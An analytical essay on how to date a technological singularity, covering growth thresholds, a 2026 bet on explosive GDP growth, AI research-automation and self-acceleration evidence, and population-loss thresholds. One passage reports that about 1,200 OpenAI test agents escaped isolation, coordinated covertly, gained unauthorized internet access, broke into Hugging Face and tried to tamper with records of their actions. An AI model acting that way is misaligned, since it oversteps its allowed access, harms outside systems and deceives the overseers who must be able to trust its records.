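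Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 in the top fifth, so six is more than expected. But an indicator can also do well under this method by continuing an old trend. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and the lab describes both as continuing their historical rise. These are much the same trends that Nordhaus found, and neither output nor productivity has yet departed from its past trend.

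### Growth in 2026

World output grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The OECD's 4 December forecast was 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The 30 percent threshold is about nine times these rates.

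Official forecasters don't expect AI to close that gap soon. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. In an IMF scenario where AI investment pays off unusually well, world output in 2029 would be just 0.6 percent higher than in the IMF's main forecast, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报.

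*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, to build a far higher scenario for world economic growth, with 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year from 2028. Growth statistics for 2027 will be enough to distinguish this scenario from the OECD's forecast.

US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence because the rate varies so much from quarter to quarter. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows rates of 0.1 percent in early 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of that year. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent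 for 2026 as a whole.

Productivity figures are more disputed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average rate (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the rise to falling working hours, as in 2009, rather than to rising output, which led the 1990s boom. The Stanford lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, found no break in labour productivity in its July update.

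### The 2026 bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the most carefully written growth threshold so far, because money depends on it. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll put the bet together in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these 4:1 odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of fast growth is above 20 percent.

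MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier. Starting from that peak, output per person would have to grow by about 3.6 percent every quarter for a year. At that pace, incomes would double in five years, compared with 37 at the historical rate.

Growth slightly below the threshold could still be a large change. If output per person grew by 12 percent a year for five years, incomes would rise by 76 percent. No rich country has come close to that in modern times, yet MacAskill's side would still lose.

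Each of the other clauses rules out a kind of false positive. Using real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, prevents higher prices from counting as growth. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes rebounds. If a recession cut output per person from 100 to 85 and a recovery brought it back to 100 within a year, annual growth would be almost 18 percent, but output would not have risen above its previous peak.

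Under another clause, only human beings count as population. Otherwise, counting AI systems as people could hide a boom. Suppose output doubled while the official population tripled because it now included AI workers. Output per "person" would fall by a third, although output per human had doubled.

The data clauses deal with revisions. If a release shows a rise of 14.5 to 15.5 percent above the peak, the bettors will wait for the third estimate. The first qualifying release outside that range settles the bet, and later revisions can't reopen it. The range looks wide enough. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the spring at an annual rate of 1.5 percent, and the third estimate raised it to 2.2 percent. Because these are annual rates, the revision changed the level of output by less than 0.2 percent.

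If the BEA abandons the series or the parties disagree about the result, a neutral arbiter they have not yet chosen will decide. The terms don't specify what must cause the growth, so despite the bet's title, MacAskill's side could win through a boom that had little to do with AI.

### How a catastrophe could meet the criterion

A more serious gap comes from dividing by the population. Output per person rises when output grows, but it also rises when people die and output holds up. If output stays the same and a share d of the population dies, output per person is multiplied by 1/(1 − d). For this to reach 1.15, d must be

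1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13

The sudden death of 13 percent of the population, or about 45 million Americans, would therefore meet the criterion even if total output did not grow. If 30 percent died, total output could fall by up to 19.5 percent and output per person would still be at least 15 percent higher than before.

Output would normally fall too, because the dead would include workers. In a standard model that gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, as Erdil and Besiroglu do in their calculation, 37 percent of the population would have to die before output per person rose by 15 percent, even if every factory and computer survived. As AI does more of the work, output depends less on people, and the required loss falls towards 13 percent. The loophole is therefore largest in the heavily automated economy that the bet is about. None of the clauses closes it, because the previous-peak rule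 guards against a fall in output, not in population.

The bettors could fix this by dividing output by the current population or by the population at the previous peak, whichever is larger. Deaths could then no longer raise the result, while ordinary population growth would count as it does now. A threshold for total output, such as the 30 percent criterion, does not have this problem.

Neither version would detect every catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky, who expects growth of 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, output never passes any of these thresholds while anyone is alive to measure it, and the test misses the most extreme outcome.

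### Goods that GDP misses

GDP counts goods mainly at the prices people pay, so a very useful free service can barely appear in it. New products are also hard to measure because statisticians have no earlier price to compare with the current one. Nordhaus quotes Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that Silicon Valley's contribution was going unnoticed "because we don't have a good way to measure it".

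Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate growth in some sectors, such as mobile phones. But he argues that if businesses were getting much better technology than the figures show, the industries that buy it would produce more from the same measured inputs. He found no broad surge in productivity outside the computer industry up to 2014.

This answer works well for software that businesses use, but less well for a free chatbot used at home, because the benefit goes straight to the user and doesn't show up in any other industry's output. The size of the threshold is a better defence, because for true growth to be 30 percent while measured growth was 3 percent, people would have to gain unmeasured goods worth about 27 percent of the economy in a single year. A smaller boom could be missed more easily, which is one reason the Stanford lab plans to add a broader measure called GDP-B.

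GDP can also overstate AI's importance, since building a data centre adds to output before anyone knows whether it will be useful. In the US figures, imports offset much of this effect. Econbrowser notes that AI investment was booming in the third quarter of 2026 but that much of the money was spent on foreign goods, so the investment's net contribution to GDP was more modest.

### Capability without growth

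AI could become able to do most work long before economic growth sped up. Governments might restrict it, companies might be slow to adopt it, or production might run short of energy and land. In the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, *AI and Growth*, Daron Acemoglu of MIT points out that complex organizations take time to adopt new applications. The OECD finds that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms with AI have not yet reorganized around it.

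Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as a possible obstacle to growth. But they think holding growth down for long would require countries to keep cooperating even though each had a strong incentive to defect and better hardware and algorithms were making AI cheaper to train. They are less impressed by arguments from physical limits. Such limits surely exist, but critics rarely calculate how much growth is possible before the economy reaches them.

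Nordhaus cites computers to answer the physical objection. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, needed trillions of times more energy per calculation than a modern desktop. This shows that one industry can greatly reduce its use of resources, but not that farming or construction can, as his own remark about eating electronic output suggests. If essential industries improve slowly, they account for a growing share of the economy's costs and hold back total growth, which economists call the Baumol effect.

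Research may also get harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in the same period just to sustain steady growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom's estimates to reach the opposite conclusion. Those estimates imply that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. This produces only slow growth with human researchers, because the supply of people grows slowly. If AI can do the research, the economy can double its researchers by investing in more computers. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the exponent for research, 0.32, and the exponent for all capital, including AI workers, add up to more than 1. The capital exponent must therefore exceed 0.68, and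 economists commonly assume that it is close to 1 when capital includes every input. The two sides agree about how hard research has become but disagree about whether AI can fully replace the researchers, which cannot be settled in advance from growth statistics.

How much a delay matters depends on which singularity the threshold is meant to detect. If superhuman AI arrived but growth stayed at 3 percent, there would be no singularity in Nordhaus's sense, which is a change in the economy. But Vinge uses the term to mean superhuman intelligence, so by his definition the threshold would give a false negative, possibly for decades.

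### Late statistics

The BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended. A month later, it revised the figure from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. Other revisions take longer and change more. Fortune reports that in February 2026, US statisticians cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which made productivity growth look much stronger than it had during the year.

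The definition can add a longer delay than the statisticians do. Suppose world growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent on 1 January and stayed there. Output would start the year at its old level and climb gradually, so that year's total would be only about 16 percent above the previous year's. The 30 percent criterion could not be met until the following year's figures came out. The bet's threshold would be reached sooner because it uses quarterly figures. If growth in US output per person made the same jump, the measured rate would pass 15 percent after two or three quarters.

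These delays make growth thresholds poor early warnings. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its indicators, Brynjolfsson said that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators". The lab's tracker still focuses on direct measures of economic impact, because earlier signals are more speculative. The main exception is the real interest rate, which could rise before output does if people expect to be much richer and so save less.

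## Capability thresholds and the claim that the singularity arrived in 2026

AI systems meet a capability threshold when they can do a stated kind of work at a stated level. This criterion measures the machines directly, so it could detect a singularity long before the economy responds. It also suits the claims Sam Altman and Elon Musk made in the summer of 2026 that the singularity had arrived, since neither was talking about GDP.

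### Three different thresholds

Expert parity requires AI to do every task at least as well as the best human experts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a stricter version used in surveys of AI researchers, in which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold is hard to reach because AI fails it if people are still better at a single task.

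Research automation is a narrower threshold than expert parity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI research automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. This threshold concerns what AI could do, so it can be met even if labs keep their human staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as systems "capable of fully building their own successors". AI could get there well before expert parity because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, unlike nursing or plumbing.

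Cunningham and colleagues define self-acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even when every outside input, such as human labour and the computing power used for training, stays the same. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the same term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

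Cunningham and colleagues show why automating research might not lead straight to self-acceleration, although I. J. Good thought it would. If ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, a lab with no human staff will still slow down. Progress could also accelerate itself while people still do part of the research. Self-acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI getting ever better at improving training code while its skill at most other work barely changes.

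### The returns condition

Whether AI progress can accelerate itself depends on how much improvement each unit of research produces. Economists measure this improvement as software efficiency, A, which rises when a lab needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

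In a standard model of innovation, efficiency grows at the speed

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. To keep that rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour pays for λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r.

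Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. Each doubling of research input must therefore yield more than one doubling of efficiency. (In the blow-up formula for fitted growth curves, λ − β is the feedback exponent e.)

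The table shows how r affects the time between doublings if adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive (λ = 1). The workforce doubles each time, so each doubling takes less time than the last if it needs less than twice as much research.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time taken, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 35% longer |
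| 1.0 | 2 times as much | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times as much | 28% shorter |

The last two rows match the range that Ho and Whitfill found in historical data from three subfields of AI research, as Chan and colleagues report. If r stayed that high after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

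Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. The data are limited, and undercounting the growth in research input makes the estimate of r too high. The DeepMind paper discusses an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues and concludes that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Compute may matter as much as r, because researchers need chips to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on how easily a lab can substitute thinking for compute, much as Nordhaus's result depends on how easily producers can substitute computers for labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, an explosion looks possible. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers a lab adds. An explosion would then require each idea to make later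 ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans could set it off. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, of traditional industries and of AI software, suggest that this doesn't happen.

According to Chan and colleagues, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Some training runs also currently take three months or more, and adding researchers won't necessarily shorten them.

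*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the test harder to pass by splitting it into an efficiency condition and a capability condition and requiring both. A lab whose models became ever cheaper to run but no better at research could therefore fail, however high its returns on efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r concern what might happen after full automation. People still do much of the work in today's labs, which weakens the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate its present strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They found that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since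 coding agents appeared.

They call this a rough calculation and say the gain has been increasing. The result is compatible with an r above 1, since acceleration could follow full automation even if today's partial automation is too weak to cause it.

### OpenAI's research agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is far short of research automation, because people still choose the tasks and judge the results. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

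A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimates how often agents complete the research tasks given to them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
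| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models.

The percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. If researchers learn to stop giving agents hopeless jobs, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI staff still criticized the agents' research judgment. Staff sampled the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

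Even with a perfect score, research might not be self-accelerating. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast and then stay at that speed. Self-acceleration requires the speed to keep rising as the models improve, without more staff or chips.

Other figures from OpenAI suggest that something is limiting what the agents contribute. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures the value of the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off despite this growth. A shortage of compute would produce this pattern, but so would agents that helped researchers choose better experiments. In that case, the number of experiments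 would understate the agents' contribution.

### A speed-up at Anthropic

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this increase.

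Outsiders can't check that judgment properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There is also a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the same training method later.

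If coding agents were the main cause, progress in OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of this in the ECI data. That makes the rival explanation plausible, though METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not. Neither explanation would establish self-acceleration, because the speed of progress can double once without increasing again.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

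Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.6 gives 0.51. The reported loss is the average over every word or piece of a word in the test text.

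*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the data (Cotra and Denain, 2026), compared 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code had been growing by about 2 percent a year and then grew by about 17 percent a year.

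This is a change in the rate of progress, which is what a test of self-acceleration should look for. But the measure leaves out a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response and warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so this curve alone would show almost none of the progress in between.

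Measures of capability and loss also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability metrics accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss curve bent, but ECI and MCI, a similar index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

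The bend may also have ordinary causes. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The dates support this. According to OpenAI's September report, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time did not overtake human working time until June. The loss curve had already bent in February, so agents probably did little to start the change, although they may have contributed to later models.

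Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. Even if the bend is real, it cannot show self-acceleration, because the definition requires fixed inputs and OpenAI says its available compute has grown significantly since 2025.

### What Altman and Musk said

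Sam Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. He added that he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". In 2025 he had said only that the world was past the event horizon. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, but the remarks it quotes include no evidence.

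Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, takes Altman to mean that AI tools increasingly help to build better AI, not that AI is smarter than people at every task. The first claim was true in July. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But some feedback of this kind is too easy a test for a singularity because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, arguably most technologies contribute to their own improvement.

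If Altman meant that the feedback was strong enough to trigger an explosion, his chief scientist, Pachocki, disagreed. In September, Pachocki, Chan and colleagues wrote that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems were probably getting close.

According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk supported the claim by posting on X about AI systems that had exceeded their assumed limits, including by hacking outside systems and solving open problems in mathematics. These events show that AI had become more capable, but not why, since steady progress directed by people would eventually produce a system that could do the same.

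The best-known hack happened during a test at OpenAI. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work on security exercises in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI said its models had been looking for material to help them complete the test.

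### The replies

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the hack showed incompetence at the companies involved. Engineers routinely confine risky software to a sealed environment, or sandbox, and he had helped design one for confidential health data. He dismissed the attack as "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of an unskilled hacker using ready-made tools.

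A better sandbox might well have stopped the agents, and weak security explains how they got out, but not why agents meant to work separately organized themselves and tried to hide the evidence. Crowcroft's description therefore seems too dismissive. He is right, though, that the episode was not evidence of a singularity. One company temporarily lost control of some agents, whereas the usual definitions require people in general to lose the ability to control or predict technology.

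Crowcroft also said that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint and, in computing, as old as compilers, the programs that translate code for machines to run. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a feedback loop is enough, but a weaker one to the returns condition, which concerns how strong the loop is. Crowcroft accepted that a time when AI produces most improvements in AI is "slowly arriving".

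The psychologist Gary Marcus applied the strictest of the three thresholds. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should match the best human experts, and that the singularity is a step beyond that. He called the idea that AI had passed that point "laughable". He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks as a test of AGI, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

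Progress since July has weakened part of this reply. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that could reasonably satisfy the last task on the list. But one task out of ten is far from expert parity. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

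Live Science supports the sceptics with a score on ARC-AGI, which tests whether AI can learn unfamiliar skills without instructions. It reports that the top model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, while people generally score close to 100 percent. The Decoder identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the test as ARC-AGI-3. The score was a fair argument against expert parity in July, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so it is not good evidence about AI in December.

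The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected more generally that, from any point on an exponential curve, progress looks "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The apparent turning point moves with the observer, like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", so feeling that one has reached a turning point is not evidence of having reached it. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

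This is a strong objection to Musk's list of recent feats, but it doesn't apply to every kind of measurement. An exponential cannot produce a measured rise in the growth rate. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so steady exponential improvement in perplexity would appear as a straight line. OpenAI's line bent, which needs an explanation other than Seth's, though gw's account of delayed human research may be enough.

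### Which thresholds AI had met

| Threshold | In July 2026 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to improve AI | Met | Met |
| OpenAI's research intern | Not announced | Met in September |
| Research automation | Not met | Not met |
| Expert parity | Not met | Not met |
| Self-acceleration | Probably not met | Cannot be judged |

The last row changes because the main estimates date from September or earlier, when the gain from AI assistance was already rising. If the gain was 9 percent for each point on the index and needed to be 15 percent, a few months of better agents could have closed much of the gap.

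A direct test would be to freeze a lab's staff and chips and see whether its progress still sped up. A company in a competitive market has little reason to try this, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need most: how fast software efficiency is rising inside the labs, how research spending is split among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The labs hold most of this information and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

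## Population-loss thresholds

A population-loss threshold dates the singularity by a sudden loss of human life, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Deaths are countable, hard to redefine and plainly important. Nobody could hide hundreds of millions of deaths, whereas AI companies can keep their research data private. The threshold would also cover the outcome that growth thresholds miss, in which the economy grows normally until everyone dies.

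No established writer seems to define the singularity by population loss. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as a radical break in human history that is triggered by AIs far more intelligent than people, lasts at most about a decade, and has outcomes that are almost impossible to foresee. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes the prediction that we should "expect the machines to take control", which is about power, not deaths. The death thresholds come from people who forecast global catastrophes and wanted to measure risk. Using those thresholds to date a singularity extends their work.

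Forecasters of catastrophe have no standard population-loss threshold either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

### The wording forecasters use

The best-known thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts on various risks, gave probabilities for two levels of disaster, catastrophe and extinction. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills "at least 10% of the world's population" within five years (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). For extinction, participants estimated the probability that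 AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that this definition didn't require everyone to die.

For pandemics, the tournament also used a 1 percent threshold. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), participants estimated the chance that a pathogen would, within five years, kill "more than 1% of humans alive at the beginning of the period". This wording is more precise than "1 percent of humanity dies" because it fixes the base population, excludes children born after the period starts, and counts only deaths caused by the pathogen.

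The forecasting site Metaculus has a set of questions called the Ragnarök series. The main question, Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, covers a fall of that size "during any period of 5 years". The site showed a 35 percent chance, from 413 forecasters. A related question, on the date of an AI catastrophe, is about deaths rather than population size. It covers an event that "claims at least 10% of the human population" in five years or less and is principally due to the deployment of AI systems.

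The series also defines near-extinction as a fall in population of at least 10 percent within five years and at least 95 percent within 25. This includes disasters that take years to reach their full death toll, for instance through famine, but excludes a gradual decline caused by low birth rates.

The 95 percent and 5,000-person thresholds are very far apart. Today, losing 95 percent of humanity would leave about 415 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the fourteenth century. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 1.7 million. One team in the tournament noted that the world's uncontacted tribes alone have about ten thousand members. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* suggests a reason for setting a threshold this low. Its author's best guess is that eventual extinction becomes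 more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because groups that small could fail to grow enough food or fall victim to a random shock.

The tournament's experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent. Superforecasters put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. The Metaculus figure is much higher, even though its test is at least as hard to meet, so the gap probably reflects differences between the forecasters. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about such risks.

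### Three tests that sound alike

The thresholds "10 percent of people die", "10 percent excess deaths" and "the population falls by 10 percent" require very different numbers of deaths, despite their similar wording. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for mid-2026 as 8.30 billion people, so 10 percent is 830 million. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives 63.6 million deaths and 132.5 million births for the year. Our World in Data has almost the same figures for 2025.

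In five ordinary years, about 320 million people die, or 3.9 percent of the population, and about 660 million are born. The table shows what each test requires if births and ordinary deaths continue at this pace.

| Test, over five years | Total deaths | Deaths above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people die, of any cause | 830 million | 510 million |
| Excess deaths reach 10% of the population | 1.15 billion | 830 million |
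| The population ends 10% lower | 1.49 billion | 1.17 billion |

The last test needs more than twice as many extra deaths as the first, because deaths must also offset 660 million births. Fewer births would lower the number needed. If no children were born in those five years, 510 million extra deaths would be enough.

Just after a sudden disaster, all three tests would give nearly the same answer. If 830 million people died in one week, ordinary births and deaths would barely change the total, since only about 2.5 million people are born and 1.2 million die in a normal week. Five years later their answers would be further apart, because the population would have grown back by about 300 million and would be only some 6 percent below its old level. The words "or less" after "5 years" let a judge avoid this problem by comparing the population just before the disaster with the population just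 after it.

If a disaster killed 830 million people at random, about 30 million of them would have died within five years anyway, so excess deaths over that period would be about 800 million, just below the threshold. A disease that killed the same number of people, but mainly old people, would cause even fewer excess deaths.

Public health statisticians often use "10 percent excess deaths" to mean 10 percent more deaths than expected, not deaths equal to 10 percent of the population. By that definition, the five-year threshold today is 32 million deaths rather than 830 million. COVID-19 exceeded 10 percent in this sense, raising deaths in 2020 and 2021 by roughly 13 percent. A bet on "10 percent excess deaths" that doesn't define the term could therefore pay out after a pandemic that killed about one person in 500.

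Counting deaths from any cause is also flawed because the ordinary death rate changes over time. The year with the fewest deaths since 1950 was 1962, with 46 million, so at least 230 million people must have died in the five years from 1950. That was over 9 percent of the 2.5 billion people then alive, in a period that nobody regards as a global catastrophe. In the Middle Ages, when three or four of every hundred people died each year, ordinary deaths would always have met the 10 percent threshold. The problem will return as the world ages. The UN projects 123 million deaths in 2100, and at that rate about 6 percent of the population would die every five years. A threshold meant for disasters therefore has to be based on deaths above the expected number or deaths from a specified cause.

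### Past disasters

None of the four disasters in the table was a technological singularity in the usual sense, so a good threshold should exclude all of them. The shares are of the world population at the time.

| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Share of humanity | 1% test | 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–51 | 25–50 million | 6–12% | Met | Possibly met |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.6% | Almost certainly met | Not met |
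| Second World War, 1939–45 | 50–85 million | 2–4% | Met | Not met |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 13–20 million | 0.2–0.3% | Not met | Not met |

Nothing in recorded history comes near 95 percent.

According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history meets the 10 percent test. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20 percent of humanity, but over a few decades. At an even pace, 20 percent would have had to die within ten years for 10 percent to die within five.

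Most of the plague's European victims died in about five years, though, and on the higher estimates they alone made up more than a tenth of the 400 to 450 million people then alive worldwide. The same wave also killed a great many people in the Middle East and North Africa. The Black Death may well have met the threshold, but historians' estimates are too rough to settle the question.

Estimates of the death toll from the 1918 influenza also fall on both sides of a threshold, in this case 1 percent of the world's population. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* puts the toll at more than 30 million, or about 1.7 percent of the 1.8 billion people then alive. The lowest modern estimate, about 17 million, is just under 1 percent. After a century of research, the highest estimate is still six times the lowest.

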